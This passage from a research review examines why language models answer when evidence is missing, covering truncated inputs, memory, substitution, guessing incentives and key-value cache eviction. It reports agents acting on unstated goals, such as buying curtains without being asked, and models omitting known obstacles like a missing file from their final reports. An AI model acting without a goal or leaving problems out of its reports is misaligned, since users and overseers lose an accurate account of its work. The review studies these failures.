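This gap was obvious, because "xxxx" is plainly not a task. DeepSeek's model nearly always mentioned it in its reasoning. In the shop, the model acted 960 times, and its reasoning acknowledged the missing requirements in 920 of those cases. It asked for information only 30 times. If each request also counts as a detected gap, the model asked the user about just 3% of the gaps it detected. The same calculation gives 25% for the household and 59% for the science experiments.

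In one case Qwen3.5-Plus had already selected grey on a page selling curtains. It noted that nobody had stated the goal, then reasoned that it must have chosen grey for a reason. It treated that earlier choice as evidence of what the user wanted and bought the curtains.

GPT-5.6 Sol's low acknowledgement rate is harder to interpret, because the model may have missed the gap or detected it without mentioning it. Its visible reasoning had a median length of 106 characters, compared with 3,056 for DeepSeek's model. The acknowledgement labels also came from another model, GPT-5.4. On a second pass, 96% of its labels were the same, which shows that they were consistent but not that they were correct.

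The models were generally more likely to act when the situation suggested an obvious next step. In the household setting, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when there was one, such as opening a safe after carrying a phone to it, but in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or destination. In a shortened contract, the notice period for price changes could be a similar cue.

Liu and colleagues also found that training can make models less responsive to their task. As they trained seven models on recorded examples, attention to the task description fell overall, while attention to the current situation rose. When they changed the task so that the recorded next action was wrong, most models repeated that action more often as training went on. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. A training method that penalises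 this insensitivity raised one model's average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%, so the problem can be at least partly corrected.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably lead a model to abstain when information is missing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models with versions of the same models trained only to follow instructions. Although the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the instruction-only versions, relative to how well they answered complete questions. They also wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, even though a model could stop once it found the gap. Earlier evidence that reasoning makes models answer despite missing information came only from Qwen models, but this comparison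 also includes Olmo, Falcon, Phi and Llama models.

Some of the newest commercial models also fail to report gaps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles", so the models had run into the problems they failed to mention.

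A model can notice a missing file more easily than a missing page, because trying to open the file produces an error. But the model may leave the error out of its final report, and a user who reads only that report won't learn about it. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Such instructions can help a model report a gap it has noticed, but they probably won't help much when a cut leaves no clues.

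## Why does a model produce an answer when the evidence is gone?

When a model answers "30 days" without having seen page 41, we need to explain where the figure came from and why the model didn't abstain. The figure could come from the model's memory or from the remaining pages. Training could have led the model to answer, either by rewarding guesses or by including many documents with missing parts. A single answer could involve all of these causes.

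### Remembering the missing fact

If models answer from memory when the evidence is missing, they should abstain less often on subjects they know. Tighidet and colleagues can test this with MemoReason, their set of Wikipedia excerpts on famous topics in real and invented versions. The invented versions keep the logic of the originals, so that, for example, the injured and the dead still add up to the total casualties. Some questions ask for information that isn't in the document, and the model should refuse to answer these.

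A model that relies on memory should refuse these questions more often in the invented version, since it can't remember anything about people who don't exist. But the differences are mostly not statistically significant, and they go in both directions. On reasoning questions, four of the nine models refused more often with the invented text and five refused less often. The two largest changes, a rise of 4.2 points and a fall of 5.5, came from two versions of the same model, OLMo-3-7B. Averaged over the nine models, the refusal rate changed by −0.3 points on reasoning questions and +0.5 on simple look-up questions. Tighidet and colleagues tentatively suggest that models answer more often about real subjects, but these averages barely support that.

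Memory could still matter more than this suggests. A model may know a famous topic but not the detail needed to answer the question, so changing the names would make little difference. When the evidence was present, familiar names and numbers raised accuracy on reasoning questions about those details by 6.5 to 8.1 points. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers on the invented texts matched the real-world fact.

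A more direct test checks what the model remembers. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic whether certain research questions had already been studied. Each question was still open and came with four papers, one of which had studied something very close to it. When Zyskind replaced that paper with one that only shared the topic, the share of answers that hedged, for instance by calling the open question partly studied, fell from 61% to 33%.

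Replacing the close paper lowered hedging by 47 points when the model didn't remember that paper, but by only 14 points when it did. After the replacement, the model hedged in 81% of the answers that still named the missing paper, compared with 17% of the others. The paper evidently still influenced the answer after it was removed from the input.

Some of the difference between 47 and 14 points may come from differences between the two companies' models. Hedging fell by about 50 points for each OpenAI model but by no more than 12 for any of Anthropic's, which remembered most of the papers. But another of Zyskind's experiments shows the effect of memory within single models. For each question in that experiment, Zyskind withheld the published paper that had answered it.

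| Model | Answering paper | Questions | Replied that the question had been studied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Supplied | 40 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Withheld, remembered | 26 | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Withheld, not remembered | 14 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Supplied | 40 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Withheld, remembered | 28 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Withheld, not remembered | 12 | 17% |

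With the paper withheld, the two models together gave the right answer to 41 of the 54 questions whose paper they remembered, but to only 4 of the other 26. This is good evidence that memory can replace deleted evidence, though the comparison is imperfect because the papers a model remembers are probably also better known. Using memory was also appropriate here, since the user had asked about the whole research literature, not just the supplied papers.

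A model can't answer from memory if it never learned the fact. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 wrong answers to questions about obscure facts and asked the models separately for the first fact that each had got wrong. The models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases, so the wrong details rarely replaced a correct fact that the model could recall.

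### Borrowing from the text that is left

The model can infer from a question what type of answer to give, and the remaining text may contain something of that type. The question about notice calls for a number of days, so if a surviving clause lets the supplier raise prices with 60 days' notice, the model may answer "60 days", which would be substitution. Recall, which is retrieving this contract's actual notice period from training, is impossible if the contract is private. A default such as 30 days also comes from training, but it reflects contracts in general.

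Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, studied substitution by putting an unrelated sentence before a factual question. In one example, a model had to name the original language of *A Secret*. It answered "French" when it saw only the question, but "Japanese" when a sentence about the Honda Civic came first. The word "Japanese" wasn't in the input, and the model seems to have combined "language" from the question with Japan from the car. A model can therefore derive a substitute from the text, which is harder to spot than a copied name.

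Across 106 million combinations of sentence and question, accuracy fell only slightly, from 47.2% to 43.1% for Llama-3, but 38.3% of that model's answers changed, so many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another. The researchers examined 500 candidate answers that ranked among a model's top three with the unrelated sentence but not among its top ten without it. Of these, 71% were of the right type and drew on something identifiable in the sentence. The researchers had selected these candidates for being driven by the added text, so the 71% shows how the sentence influences answers but doesn't measure how often it does. Llama-3's top answer was a candidate of this kind about a quarter of the time.

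Cheng and colleagues also switched off certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, and found that this could change the answer from "Japanese" back to "French". This is stronger evidence for substitution than the pattern of answers alone. These were base models, trained only to predict text, so substitution doesn't depend on rewards for guessing. But they were completing an unfinished sentence, which left little room to abstain.

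Text in the input can override a fact that the model can otherwise recall. Sadi and colleagues inserted a false statement, such as one giving Sydney as Australia's capital, among 30 lines of true but unrelated statements. Even on questions they had answered correctly without the text, small models that use attention repeated the falsehood at least 93.5% of the time. The exception was the smallest model, which often couldn't read the inserted line. The figure overstates the risk from a leftover clause, because the inserted line directly answered the question and the researchers had used worked examples to instruct the models to answer only from the text.

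We can find out where an answer comes from by editing the leftover clause and checking whether the answer changes with it. Suppose a contract is so well known that a model may have learned its 90-day notice period in training. We cut page 41 and test four versions of the remaining text. The table shows the answer we would expect from each source.

| Source of the answer | Price clause has 60 days | Price clause has 45 days | Price clause deleted | 60 days, parties renamed |
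| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substitution | 60 | 45 | No candidate left | 60 |
| Default | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Recall | 90 | 90 | 90 | Nothing to recall |

Editing the clause distinguishes substitution from the other two sources, and renaming the parties distinguishes recall from a default. Unusual figures, such as 47 days, would work best because a match is then unlikely to be luck. Substitution would also help explain why Gemma made more errors with insufficient text than with none.

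### Tests that reward guessing

A model can have a plausible candidate and still abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because the usual tests reward it. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and they also give 0 for "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

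*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Abstaining scores 0, so any guess that might be right has a better expected score. If the model thinks there is a 35% chance that the notice period is 30 days, it should answer "30 days". Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that researchers checked gave no credit for abstaining.

They propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers. The expected score is then

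*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, which would set the threshold at two-thirds.) If a model is 80% sure, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. If it is 60% sure, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. The guess of 30 days, which has a 35% chance of being right, would now lose 1.6 points on average.

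Kalai and colleagues point out that searching for documents doesn't remove this incentive to guess, because the scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search doesn't produce a confident answer. The same is true when a length limit removes the evidence.

The arithmetic is correct, but it describes an ideal test-taker and doesn't prove that real models guess for this reason. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, provide some evidence of the pressure on developers. They had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice each and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. With this rule, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with a 1-point penalty for errors rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which means its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of the questions. A developer who compared only accuracy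 would reject the version that abstains, even though it makes far fewer errors.

The researchers also wrote the scoring rule into the questions. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained every time. They must have either overestimated how often they were right or answered despite low confidence. Models therefore still guess when the instructions no longer reward it. These questions came without documents, so the result may not apply exactly to shortened inputs.

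According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, evaluations mostly encourage guessing rather than directly causing hallucinations. Fabrication can start earlier, when a model learns to predict text. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that after this stage, the share of facts a model gets wrong is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Rewards for guessing therefore better explain why later training fails to remove fabrication than why it starts.

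Human preferences may also push a model to answer without the evidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, and the reward model learns the same preference.

But a trained model can also be too reluctant to state a conclusion that it gives when asked for a yes-or-no answer. Zyskind asked GPT-6 Astra about 40 questions from newly accepted research papers. When it had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time and mostly hedged.

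### Learning from documents that were cut

Models may also learn to supply missing details because their training documents were incomplete. Developers commonly join these documents end to end and split the result into pieces of equal length, which can separate a news report from its summary. In an example from *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the summary mentions an earthquake on Monday morning, but the sentence that gives the day is in another piece. Training still rewards the model for predicting "Monday morning", so it learns to produce a detail that nothing in its input supports. The researchers think this also teaches models to ignore such details when the input does contain them.

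A simple sequence of zeros and ones illustrates the problem. The first digit is a coin toss, and each later digit matches it with probability *p*, which is above one half. A model trained on sequences missing their first digit predicts complete sequences worse than one trained on complete sequences, even with unlimited training data. Its disadvantage shrinks as it reads more of the sequence, and shrinks faster when *p* is high. A missing fact therefore does less lasting harm to predictions if the text soon repeats it.

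The remedy, called Best-fit Packing, splits a document only if it is longer than the training piece. It then takes the documents from longest to shortest and puts each into the piece with the smallest space that can hold it. This created at most 0.003% more pieces than the ordinary method, so it added almost no computation. Ding and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with each method, using pieces of about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

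| Measure | Piece length | Ordinary splitting | Best-fit Packing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs using an undefined name, HumanEval | 2,000 | 5.10 | 2.41 |
| Programs using an undefined name, MBPP | 2,000 | 9.52 | 3.97 |
| Correct answers from passages that contradict memory | 2,000 | 45.6 | 51.0 |
| Correct answers from passages that contradict memory | 8,000 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| Faithfulness score for news summaries | 2,000 | 32.8 | 39.6 |
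| Faithfulness score for news summaries | 8,000 | 48.9 | 49.7 |

The paper's headline result, a reduction in hallucination of up to 58.3%, is the drop from 9.52% to 3.97% on MBPP, a set of programming tasks. It applies only to code, where using an undefined name is a clear, countable error. The gains on ordinary text were smaller. The last improvement in the table wasn't statistically significant, and on a second set of summaries the new method made no significant difference with either length.

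The experiment changed how the training text was split and kept the rest of the training nearly the same, so it is good evidence that training on cut documents makes models less faithful. The benefit for both text measures in the table was smaller with longer pieces, because ordinary splitting then cuts fewer documents. The effect may therefore be weaker in current models if they train on much longer pieces. Best-fit Packing couldn't have kept the supply contract whole, because the contract is 40,000 tokens long, about five times the length of even the longer pieces.

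Later evidence is indirect. Sadi and colleagues compared Pythia, which uses attention, with Mamba, which combines its input differently. Both model families had learned from the same collection of text. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the inserted falsehoods in 95.5% of the longer texts and Mamba in 76.3%, so the way a model processes its input matters as well as the text it learned from. This doesn't contradict Ding and colleagues, but confirming their explanation would require repeating their experiment with a current model and measuring how often it abstains when evidence is missing.

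### Famous facts, private documents and invented entities

The explanations lead to different predictions depending on whether the model could have learned the missing fact. The table shows the result expected under each explanation if no other applied.

| Explanation | Famous fact | Private document | Invented entity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | Answers, usually correctly | Abstains | Abstains |
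| Substitution | May answer wrongly if the text offers a candidate | Answers if the text offers a candidate | Same as for a private document |
| Reward for guessing | Answers, often correctly | Answers with its best guess | Answers with its best guess |
| Cut training documents | Supplies a detail that fits | Supplies a detail that fits | Supplies a detail that fits |

Recall alone doesn't explain why models answer without evidence. Invented entities are the clearest test of this, because a model can't have learned about them in training. In Roig's tests on invented documents, the median model still made up an answer to about 26% of the unanswerable questions. The small differences in MemoReason are also consistent with recall not being the only cause.

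Plausibility seems to affect how models answer even when they have nothing to recall. Zyskind combined real research terms into 83 questions that no paper had answered. Models implied that earlier work had at least partly answered the question 1% of the time when the combination was nonsense, 7% when it was far-fetched and 19% when it was plausible. A question about a contract's notice period is highly plausible, because most supply contracts have one.

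For famous facts, Zyskind's results with withheld papers suggest that models answer largely from memory. Rewards for guessing could also lead models to answer here, but they don't explain why the two models did so much better on papers they remembered. To separate guessing from a habit of filling gaps learned from cut documents, researchers could tell the model that wrong answers will be penalized. A model that guesses for points should then abstain more often, while one that has learned to fill gaps may not.

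A private contract and an invented one are equally new to a model, so it should treat them in much the same way if they are similarly written. Tests with invented documents are therefore a better guide than tests with Wikipedia articles to how a model will handle a company's own files. If the company tested a model by deleting key sentences from articles on famous subjects, the model would answer some questions correctly from memory and look more reliable than it would be with the supply contract.

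## What is different when evidence is evicted from the key-value cache?

With eviction, the model processes all 60 pages of the supply contract, including the notice period on page 41. The system then deletes part of what the model has stored, usually before the answer begins. When a system cuts text from the input instead, the model never receives the missing page.

### From reading to deletion

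Entries are evicted from the cache to save memory. Alongside each token's key, every layer of the model stores a value, which holds the information that later tokens retrieve. Kang and Yoo (2026), in *When to Evict, Not What to Keep*, put the cache of a model with 8 billion parameters at roughly 16 GiB for 128,000 tokens, about as much memory as the model itself takes up. At that rate, the 40,000-token contract takes up 5 GiB, and a server needs a separate cache for every conversation it handles.

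Eviction usually has four steps:

1. The model reads the whole input and stores a key and a value for every token.
2. A rule scores each entry by how useful it is likely to be.
3. The system keeps the highest-scoring entries up to a fixed budget and permanently deletes the rest.
4. The model writes its answer using what remains.

Many rules apply the budget separately to each attention head, so the "90" on page 41 can be kept for some heads and evicted for others. If the answer is long, the system may repeat the second and third steps about every hundred tokens, because the model's output also fills the cache.

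Eviction doesn't change the text of the conversation. A developer who searches the exact input sent to the model will still find page 41 of the contract, so this search detects truncation but not eviction.

### What the rules keep

Five well-known rules differ mainly in where their scores come from. Suppose the user has uploaded the contract but hasn't yet asked about notice.

- StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens, which attract attention whatever their content, and the most recent ones. It deletes page 41, much as a cut through the middle of the text would.
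- H2O adds up the attention that each token has received so far and keeps the highest totals along with some recent tokens. Page 41 survives only if later clauses drew on it heavily.
- SnapKV uses the attention from the last few tokens of the input, of which there were 8 in Kang and Yoo's tests. This would favour page 41 if the input ended with the question about notice, but here it ends with the signatures.
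- KVzip makes the model repeat the text chunk by chunk and keeps the entries that it relied on to do so. Repeating page 41 requires looking up "90", so that entry should score well.
- Expected Attention estimates how much attention future tokens will pay to each entry. Whether page 41 survives depends on how closely the estimate matches the real question.

H2O and SnapKV use past attention to predict future attention. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a similar rule as resting on the hypothesis that tokens that were pivotal once stay pivotal. Moschella, Manduchi and Sener (2026), in *Learning to Evict from Key-Value Cache*, object that which tokens are useful changes as the model generates text, so past attention and recency are only indirect signs of which will be useful later.

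*ForesightKV* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these predictions miss by comparing the rules with a hindsight rule, which could use the attention that each token later received. With a budget of 1,024 entries and a deletion every 256 tokens, the model's prediction loss rose by 7% under the hindsight rule, 27% under H2O and 41% under SnapKV. Most of the damage under H2O and SnapKV therefore came from deleting the wrong entries, not from the small size of the cache.

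### The error in one attention step

For each new token, an attention head takes a weighted average of the stored values. If entry *i* has value *vᵢ* and receives a share *aᵢ* of the attention, the output with the full cache is

*o* = Σ *aᵢvᵢ*

Let *e* be the total share that goes to the entries the system will delete. Kang and Yoo split the sum into two parts:

*o* = (1 − *e*)*K* + *eD*

Here *K* is the average value of the kept entries and *D* is the average value of the deleted ones, both weighted by attention. After the deletion, the shares of the kept entries grow until they add up to 1 again, so the new output is simply *K*. The output has changed by

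*K* − *o* = *K* − (1 − *e*)*K* − *eD* = *e*(*K* − *D*)

The size of the error is therefore the lost attention share, *e*, times the difference between the two averages. Deleting a clause does no harm at this step if the clause would have received no attention, or if the remaining text supplies the same information. Dong and colleagues derive a matching upper limit of 2*Ce* on the error when no value vector is longer than *C*. This limit is the argument for deleting the entries that receive the least attention.

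The difficulty is that *e* depends on which token's query is used. Suppose the phrase "90 days" gets 0.1% of the attention when the rule scores it. For simplicity, let each value be a single number, averaging 30 for the kept entries and 90 for the phrase.

| | Attention to the phrase | Output, full cache | Output after deletion | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At scoring | 0.1% | 30.06 | 30 | 0.06 |
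| When the question arrives | 60% | 66 | 30 | 36 |

The error is 600 times larger once the question arrives, although the system deleted the same phrase. The phrase's match score needs to rise by only about 7.3 relative to the others to produce this jump, because attention shares depend exponentially on how well a query matches a key. Choosing which entries to delete before the question is known is therefore the risky case, because a low score at that point is a poor guide to whether the phrase will matter.

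The same arithmetic suggests how a wrong answer could replace the right one. If a clause on price changes would have received 20% of the attention with the full cache, deleting the phrase raises the clause's share to 0.2/0.4, or 50%, so the clause contributes more to the output.

Real caches lose a substantial share of attention even when the question is part of the input. Kang and Yoo found that SnapKV, with a budget of 128 entries per head, evicted entries that would have received 16.7% of the model's attention while it answered. The median was 9.4%, but in the worst tenth of cases the share was at least 43%.

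A smaller *e* doesn't always produce better answers. When Kang and Yoo removed a smoothing step from SnapKV, the rule missed 11.5% less attention, but the average score on a set of long-document tasks fell by 1.7 points. Removing the step also shortened the average run of neighbouring tokens kept from about 10 to under 2, and half of a phrase may receive a lot of attention and still be useless. The formula also covers only one head at one step, whereas an answer depends on many heads and layers.

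### Before or after the question

Tests that reuse one cache for many questions match the worked example. *KVzip* (2025) reports that earlier eviction rules lost accuracy in such tests after deleting only 10% of the entries, while its own method shrank the cache by up to 70% with negligible loss. The method has the model repeat the text, as a stand-in for every question a user might ask about it.

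This protection requires extra computation, because the model has to process the text again. *EchoPress* (Lin, Geng and Bourgeat, 2026) cuts the extra work by a factor of 1.7 to 19.6 by reconstructing only the first chunk and estimating the other scores from it. It matches KVzip's accuracy while deleting 50% to 90% of the entries. *KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) picks out informative tokens with a lightweight rule and reprocesses only those. On one benchmark, it beat the next-best method by more than 40 points with 2% of the cache left, so the choice of rule matters most when very little of the cache is kept.

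Knowing the question may not be enough if the deletion still happens before the answer starts. Kang and Yoo let the model write the first two tokens of its answer with the full cache, and only then evicted entries using SnapKV's usual scores. The average score across five models and three budgets rose from 35.3 to 44.2, compared with 44.3 without eviction. The gain is surprisingly large for one extra decoding step, and some of it may come from short answers that were largely settled before the deletion. Delaying eviction also can't help with the next question, because the entries deleted for the first one can't be recovered.

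In *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026) used a test in which the right reply to some questions is "I don't know". With an uncompressed cache, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 79 when it was given the questions only after the point where pruning would happen, and 52 when it had the list beforehand. They suggest that pruning with the questions in view makes models commit to an answer too early. But nothing had been deleted from the cache in either case, so the drop must have another cause, perhaps the list of questions itself.

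### Traces of the deleted text

If a system cuts page 41 from the text before the model processes it, nothing the model computes depends on that page. If the system instead evicts the page's entries from the key-value cache, the remaining entries can still reflect the page, because the model computed them while page 41 was visible.

The traces build up layer by layer. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens, which affects the token's key and value in the next layer. By the middle layers, the entry for a word on page 50 may contain something about the notice period. The entries for pages 1 to 40 can't contain any trace of it, since a token attends only to the text before it. If the user asks the question before the deletion, the notice period is most likely to survive in the entries for the question.

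A model might therefore answer "90 days" from a cache that no longer holds any entry for page 41. The answer would still come from the contract rather than from a guess or the model's training, although nobody could identify the cache entry that supplied it.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, October 2026) shows how strongly such traces can affect what a model reports about itself. The researchers gave four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a question and a one-sentence document, which might say that the capital of France is Tokyo. The prompt told the models to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted what they knew, so they answered "Tokyo". The researchers then asked where the answer came from, and the model had to reply "context" for the document or "knowledge" for its own memory.

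The researchers edited the cache after the model answered but before they asked it for the source of its answer. The table shows how often each edit changed the reported source.

| Edit | Reports that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Delete the false document's entries | 0% |
| Replace the false document with an irrelevant one | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that supports the answer | 0% |
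| Transplant the question-and-answer entries from a run with a different source | 100% |

The results were the same for all four models. The two runs in each transplant had identical questions and answers and differed only in the document the model had read beforehand. A model that had answered "Paris" from memory reported "context" as its source after receiving cache entries from a run with a supporting document, even though its own document was still irrelevant. Transplants between runs with the same kind of source changed nothing.

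The models could still read the replacement documents, since they could quote them when asked. They named their source from information they had stored while reading the question and writing the answer, evidently without checking the document again.

The researchers repeated both kinds of edit with Wikipedia paragraphs. After they deleted or replaced the paragraph that had supplied the answer, the models still reported "context" in at least 98.4% of cases. Transplants changed between 97.2% and 100% of the reports.

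A user who asks "Did you get that from the contract?" therefore can't find out whether the relevant page is still in the cache. Asking for a quotation may not reveal this either. When the researchers deleted the document's entries and asked for the text, Qwen3-32B reconstructed it from its own answer in 26.2% of cases. It could do this because the documents were single sentences built around the answer. A contract clause would be much harder to recreate.

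Afendulev and colleagues counted only runs in which the model had first given the expected answer and the expected source, and they used a single wording of the source question. They don't know whether the stored trace records that a document was available or that the model used it. They also didn't test how accurate a model's reports of its sources are in ordinary use. The largest limit for silent removal is that they deleted the document after the model had answered, so we can't tell from the experiment what a model would report if the deletion came first.

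### Lost details and invented topics

Traces are a poor substitute for the original entries when a question requires an exact detail. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *No Token Left Behind*, gave an early report of hallucination caused by eviction, using H2O to delete half the cache. When asked to recall a topic from earlier in a conversation, a model named one that had never come up. In another example, it had lost the passage about Galileo's book *Two New Sciences* but retained the year of publication. A third reply was unsafe because the system had evicted the developer's safety instructions. The researchers pointed out that neither the user nor the provider would know that such details were gone.

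These individual examples show that eviction can lead to invented answers, but not how often it does. Yang and colleagues also ran a larger test, in which the model had to find a random string in a list. The test measures only accuracy, so it doesn't separate invented answers from abstentions. The table shows the results under H2O when the system deleted the low-scoring entries and when it instead stored them at reduced precision (4 or 2 bits per number).

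| Entries kept at full precision | Others deleted | Others at 2 bits | Others at 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 43.2% | 84.6% | 100% |
| 25% | 10.6% | 68.0% | 100% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 64.0% | 100% |

Since a low-precision copy of the low-scoring entries restored the answers, those entries must have held information that the remaining entries lacked. Keeping such a copy can even take less memory than deleting entries. With 20% of the entries at full precision and the rest at 3 bits, the cache was 36% of its original size and accuracy was 100%. Deleting half the entries left a larger cache and an accuracy of 43.2%.

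Random strings are close to a worst case because nothing else in the text helps to recover them, and a notice period is similar in this respect. Dong and colleagues found that eviction did the most harm to tokens that the model would otherwise have predicted confidently, often numbers, symbols or names that had appeared earlier. In one example, the model originally gave 8 × 9 × 5 × 7 as 2520, but after eviction it predicted 8520.

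Models can lose more of the cache when the input is ordinary prose. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues tested five models on passages of about 30 to 1,300 words and found that hallucinations rose sharply only when about 90% of the cache was gone. The rise coincided with a jump in the share of the answer's tokens that no attention head had kept, which they call the global eviction ratio. Until then, an entry deleted from one head often remained in another. They also describe failures in which the answer's tokens remained in the cache, but too many heads concentrated on the same tokens for the model to use the evidence.

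The 90% threshold shouldn't be taken as a safe limit for other systems, because it comes from short texts and particular eviction rules. Yang and colleagues saw serious losses at 50%. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) adds that when a prompt contains several instructions, eviction can fall mostly on one of them, so a modest overall rate may still remove nearly all of that instruction.

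### Correct answers that have lost their support

Accuracy can also hide damage if a model keeps the answer but loses the reasoning behind it. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, August 2026) tested this with eleven ways of shrinking the cache. Ten evict tokens, and the eleventh, KIVI, keeps every token at 2-bit precision.

The main model, Qwen3-8B, first reasoned about each question with a full cache. Each method then compressed the cache entries for that reasoning, and the model wrote its final response. The ten eviction methods had a budget of 256 tokens. The reasoning was therefore identical for all methods, and only the model's access to it differed.

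They measured accuracy, the share of correct answers whose written justification was faulty, and how often the model's final answer stayed the same after they inserted a false answer into its reasoning. Another language model judged the justifications, and it agreed with a human checker on 94.6% of a sample. The table shows results, in percent, for competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and questions about long texts (RULER).

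| Task | Cache | Correct | Correct answers with faulty reasoning | Answer unchanged by false claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME | Full | 67.4 | 4.3 | 92.8 |
| AIME | KIVI | 67.4 | 4.5 | 90.7 |
| AIME | SnapKV | 50.0 | 65.5 | 61.6 |
| GPQA | Full | 57.7 | 42.3 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | KIVI | 58.8 | 55.5 | 92.9 |
| GPQA | SnapKV | 56.7 | 76.9 | 82.7 |
| RULER | Full | 78.9 | 13.4 | 71.3 |
| RULER | KIVI | 64.3 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
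| RULER | SnapKV | 59.5 | 29.0 | 52.8 |

On GPQA, SnapKV lowered accuracy by only 1 point, but the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning rose from 42% to 77%. On AIME, the model using SnapKV still got half the questions right, but only 17% of all its answers were both correct and properly justified. The same model scored about 18% without any reasoning, so by this stricter standard SnapKV removed the benefit of reasoning.

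Ai and colleagues selected AIME questions on which the full and compressed caches led to the same correct answer and the original reasoning was sound, so the justifications were not already faulty before compression. The justification became faulty in 64.8% of these cases with SnapKV, but in only 4.2% with KIVI. In most of SnapKV's faulty cases, the model built an unsupported derivation around the correct answer.

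RULER is the closest of these tasks to the contract question, because its answers depend on specific facts in 32,000 tokens of text. Accuracy itself fell on RULER, to between 28% and 61% with the ten eviction methods. But KIVI, which deletes no tokens, also lost almost 15 points, so eviction wasn't the only cause.

The gap between answers and reasoning may also be smaller in ordinary use. In a check on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, Ai and colleagues compressed the cache while the model was still reasoning. SnapKV's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 26.7%, but none of its eight correct answers had faulty reasoning. Eight answers are too few to show that the problem disappears, but the result suggests that continuous eviction may simply cause more wrong answers, which are easier to detect. Ai and colleagues note that their main experiment doesn't simulate a deployed system or identify which entries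 hold the answer and which hold its support.

Larger budgets helped accuracy first. On AIME, the justifications remained worse than with the full cache at every budget up to 8,192 tokens.

### Fragments, re-checking and loops

Eviction can leave parts of a sentence behind, and these fragments seem to cause additional problems. *SkipKV* (Tian, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) examines R-KV, a rule that deletes tokens it considers repetitive. In one example, a model had to simplify (1 + 2i)6 − 3i, which takes one line, and soon reached the right answer, 6 + 9i. R-KV kept scattered pieces of that answer in the cache. The model then checked its result eight times and wrote 1,517 tokens.

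Tian and colleagues found that, on 500 mathematics problems, models using R-KV wrote longer responses than models with a full cache at every cache budget they tried. They suggest that the model regenerates steps it can no longer retrieve, and that a partial answer prompts it to verify the rest. The longer responses are well documented, but the evidence for this explanation comes largely from inspecting examples.

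In the worst case, the model keeps generating text until it reaches the token limit, without giving an answer. *EPIKV* (Kolawole and Smith, 2026) counted these responses separately from finished wrong answers, using a limit of 8,192 tokens. With a cache budget of 1,024 tokens, the eviction rule H2O raised the number of errors by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 104 to 172 out of 495. Responses that hit the limit rose from 55 to 124, while finished wrong answers went from 49 to 48, so unfinished responses accounted for the whole increase. Another rule, ThinKV, was an exception because it also tripled the number of finished wrong answers.

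In one example, a model with 8 billion parameters found the correct answer, 2220, then repeated "which is 2220" 279 times and wrote the digit 2 until it reached the length limit. The looping stopped when the system kept the cache entries that the model's most recent tokens were using. Keeping more entries based on a score fixed in advance usually made the looping worse.

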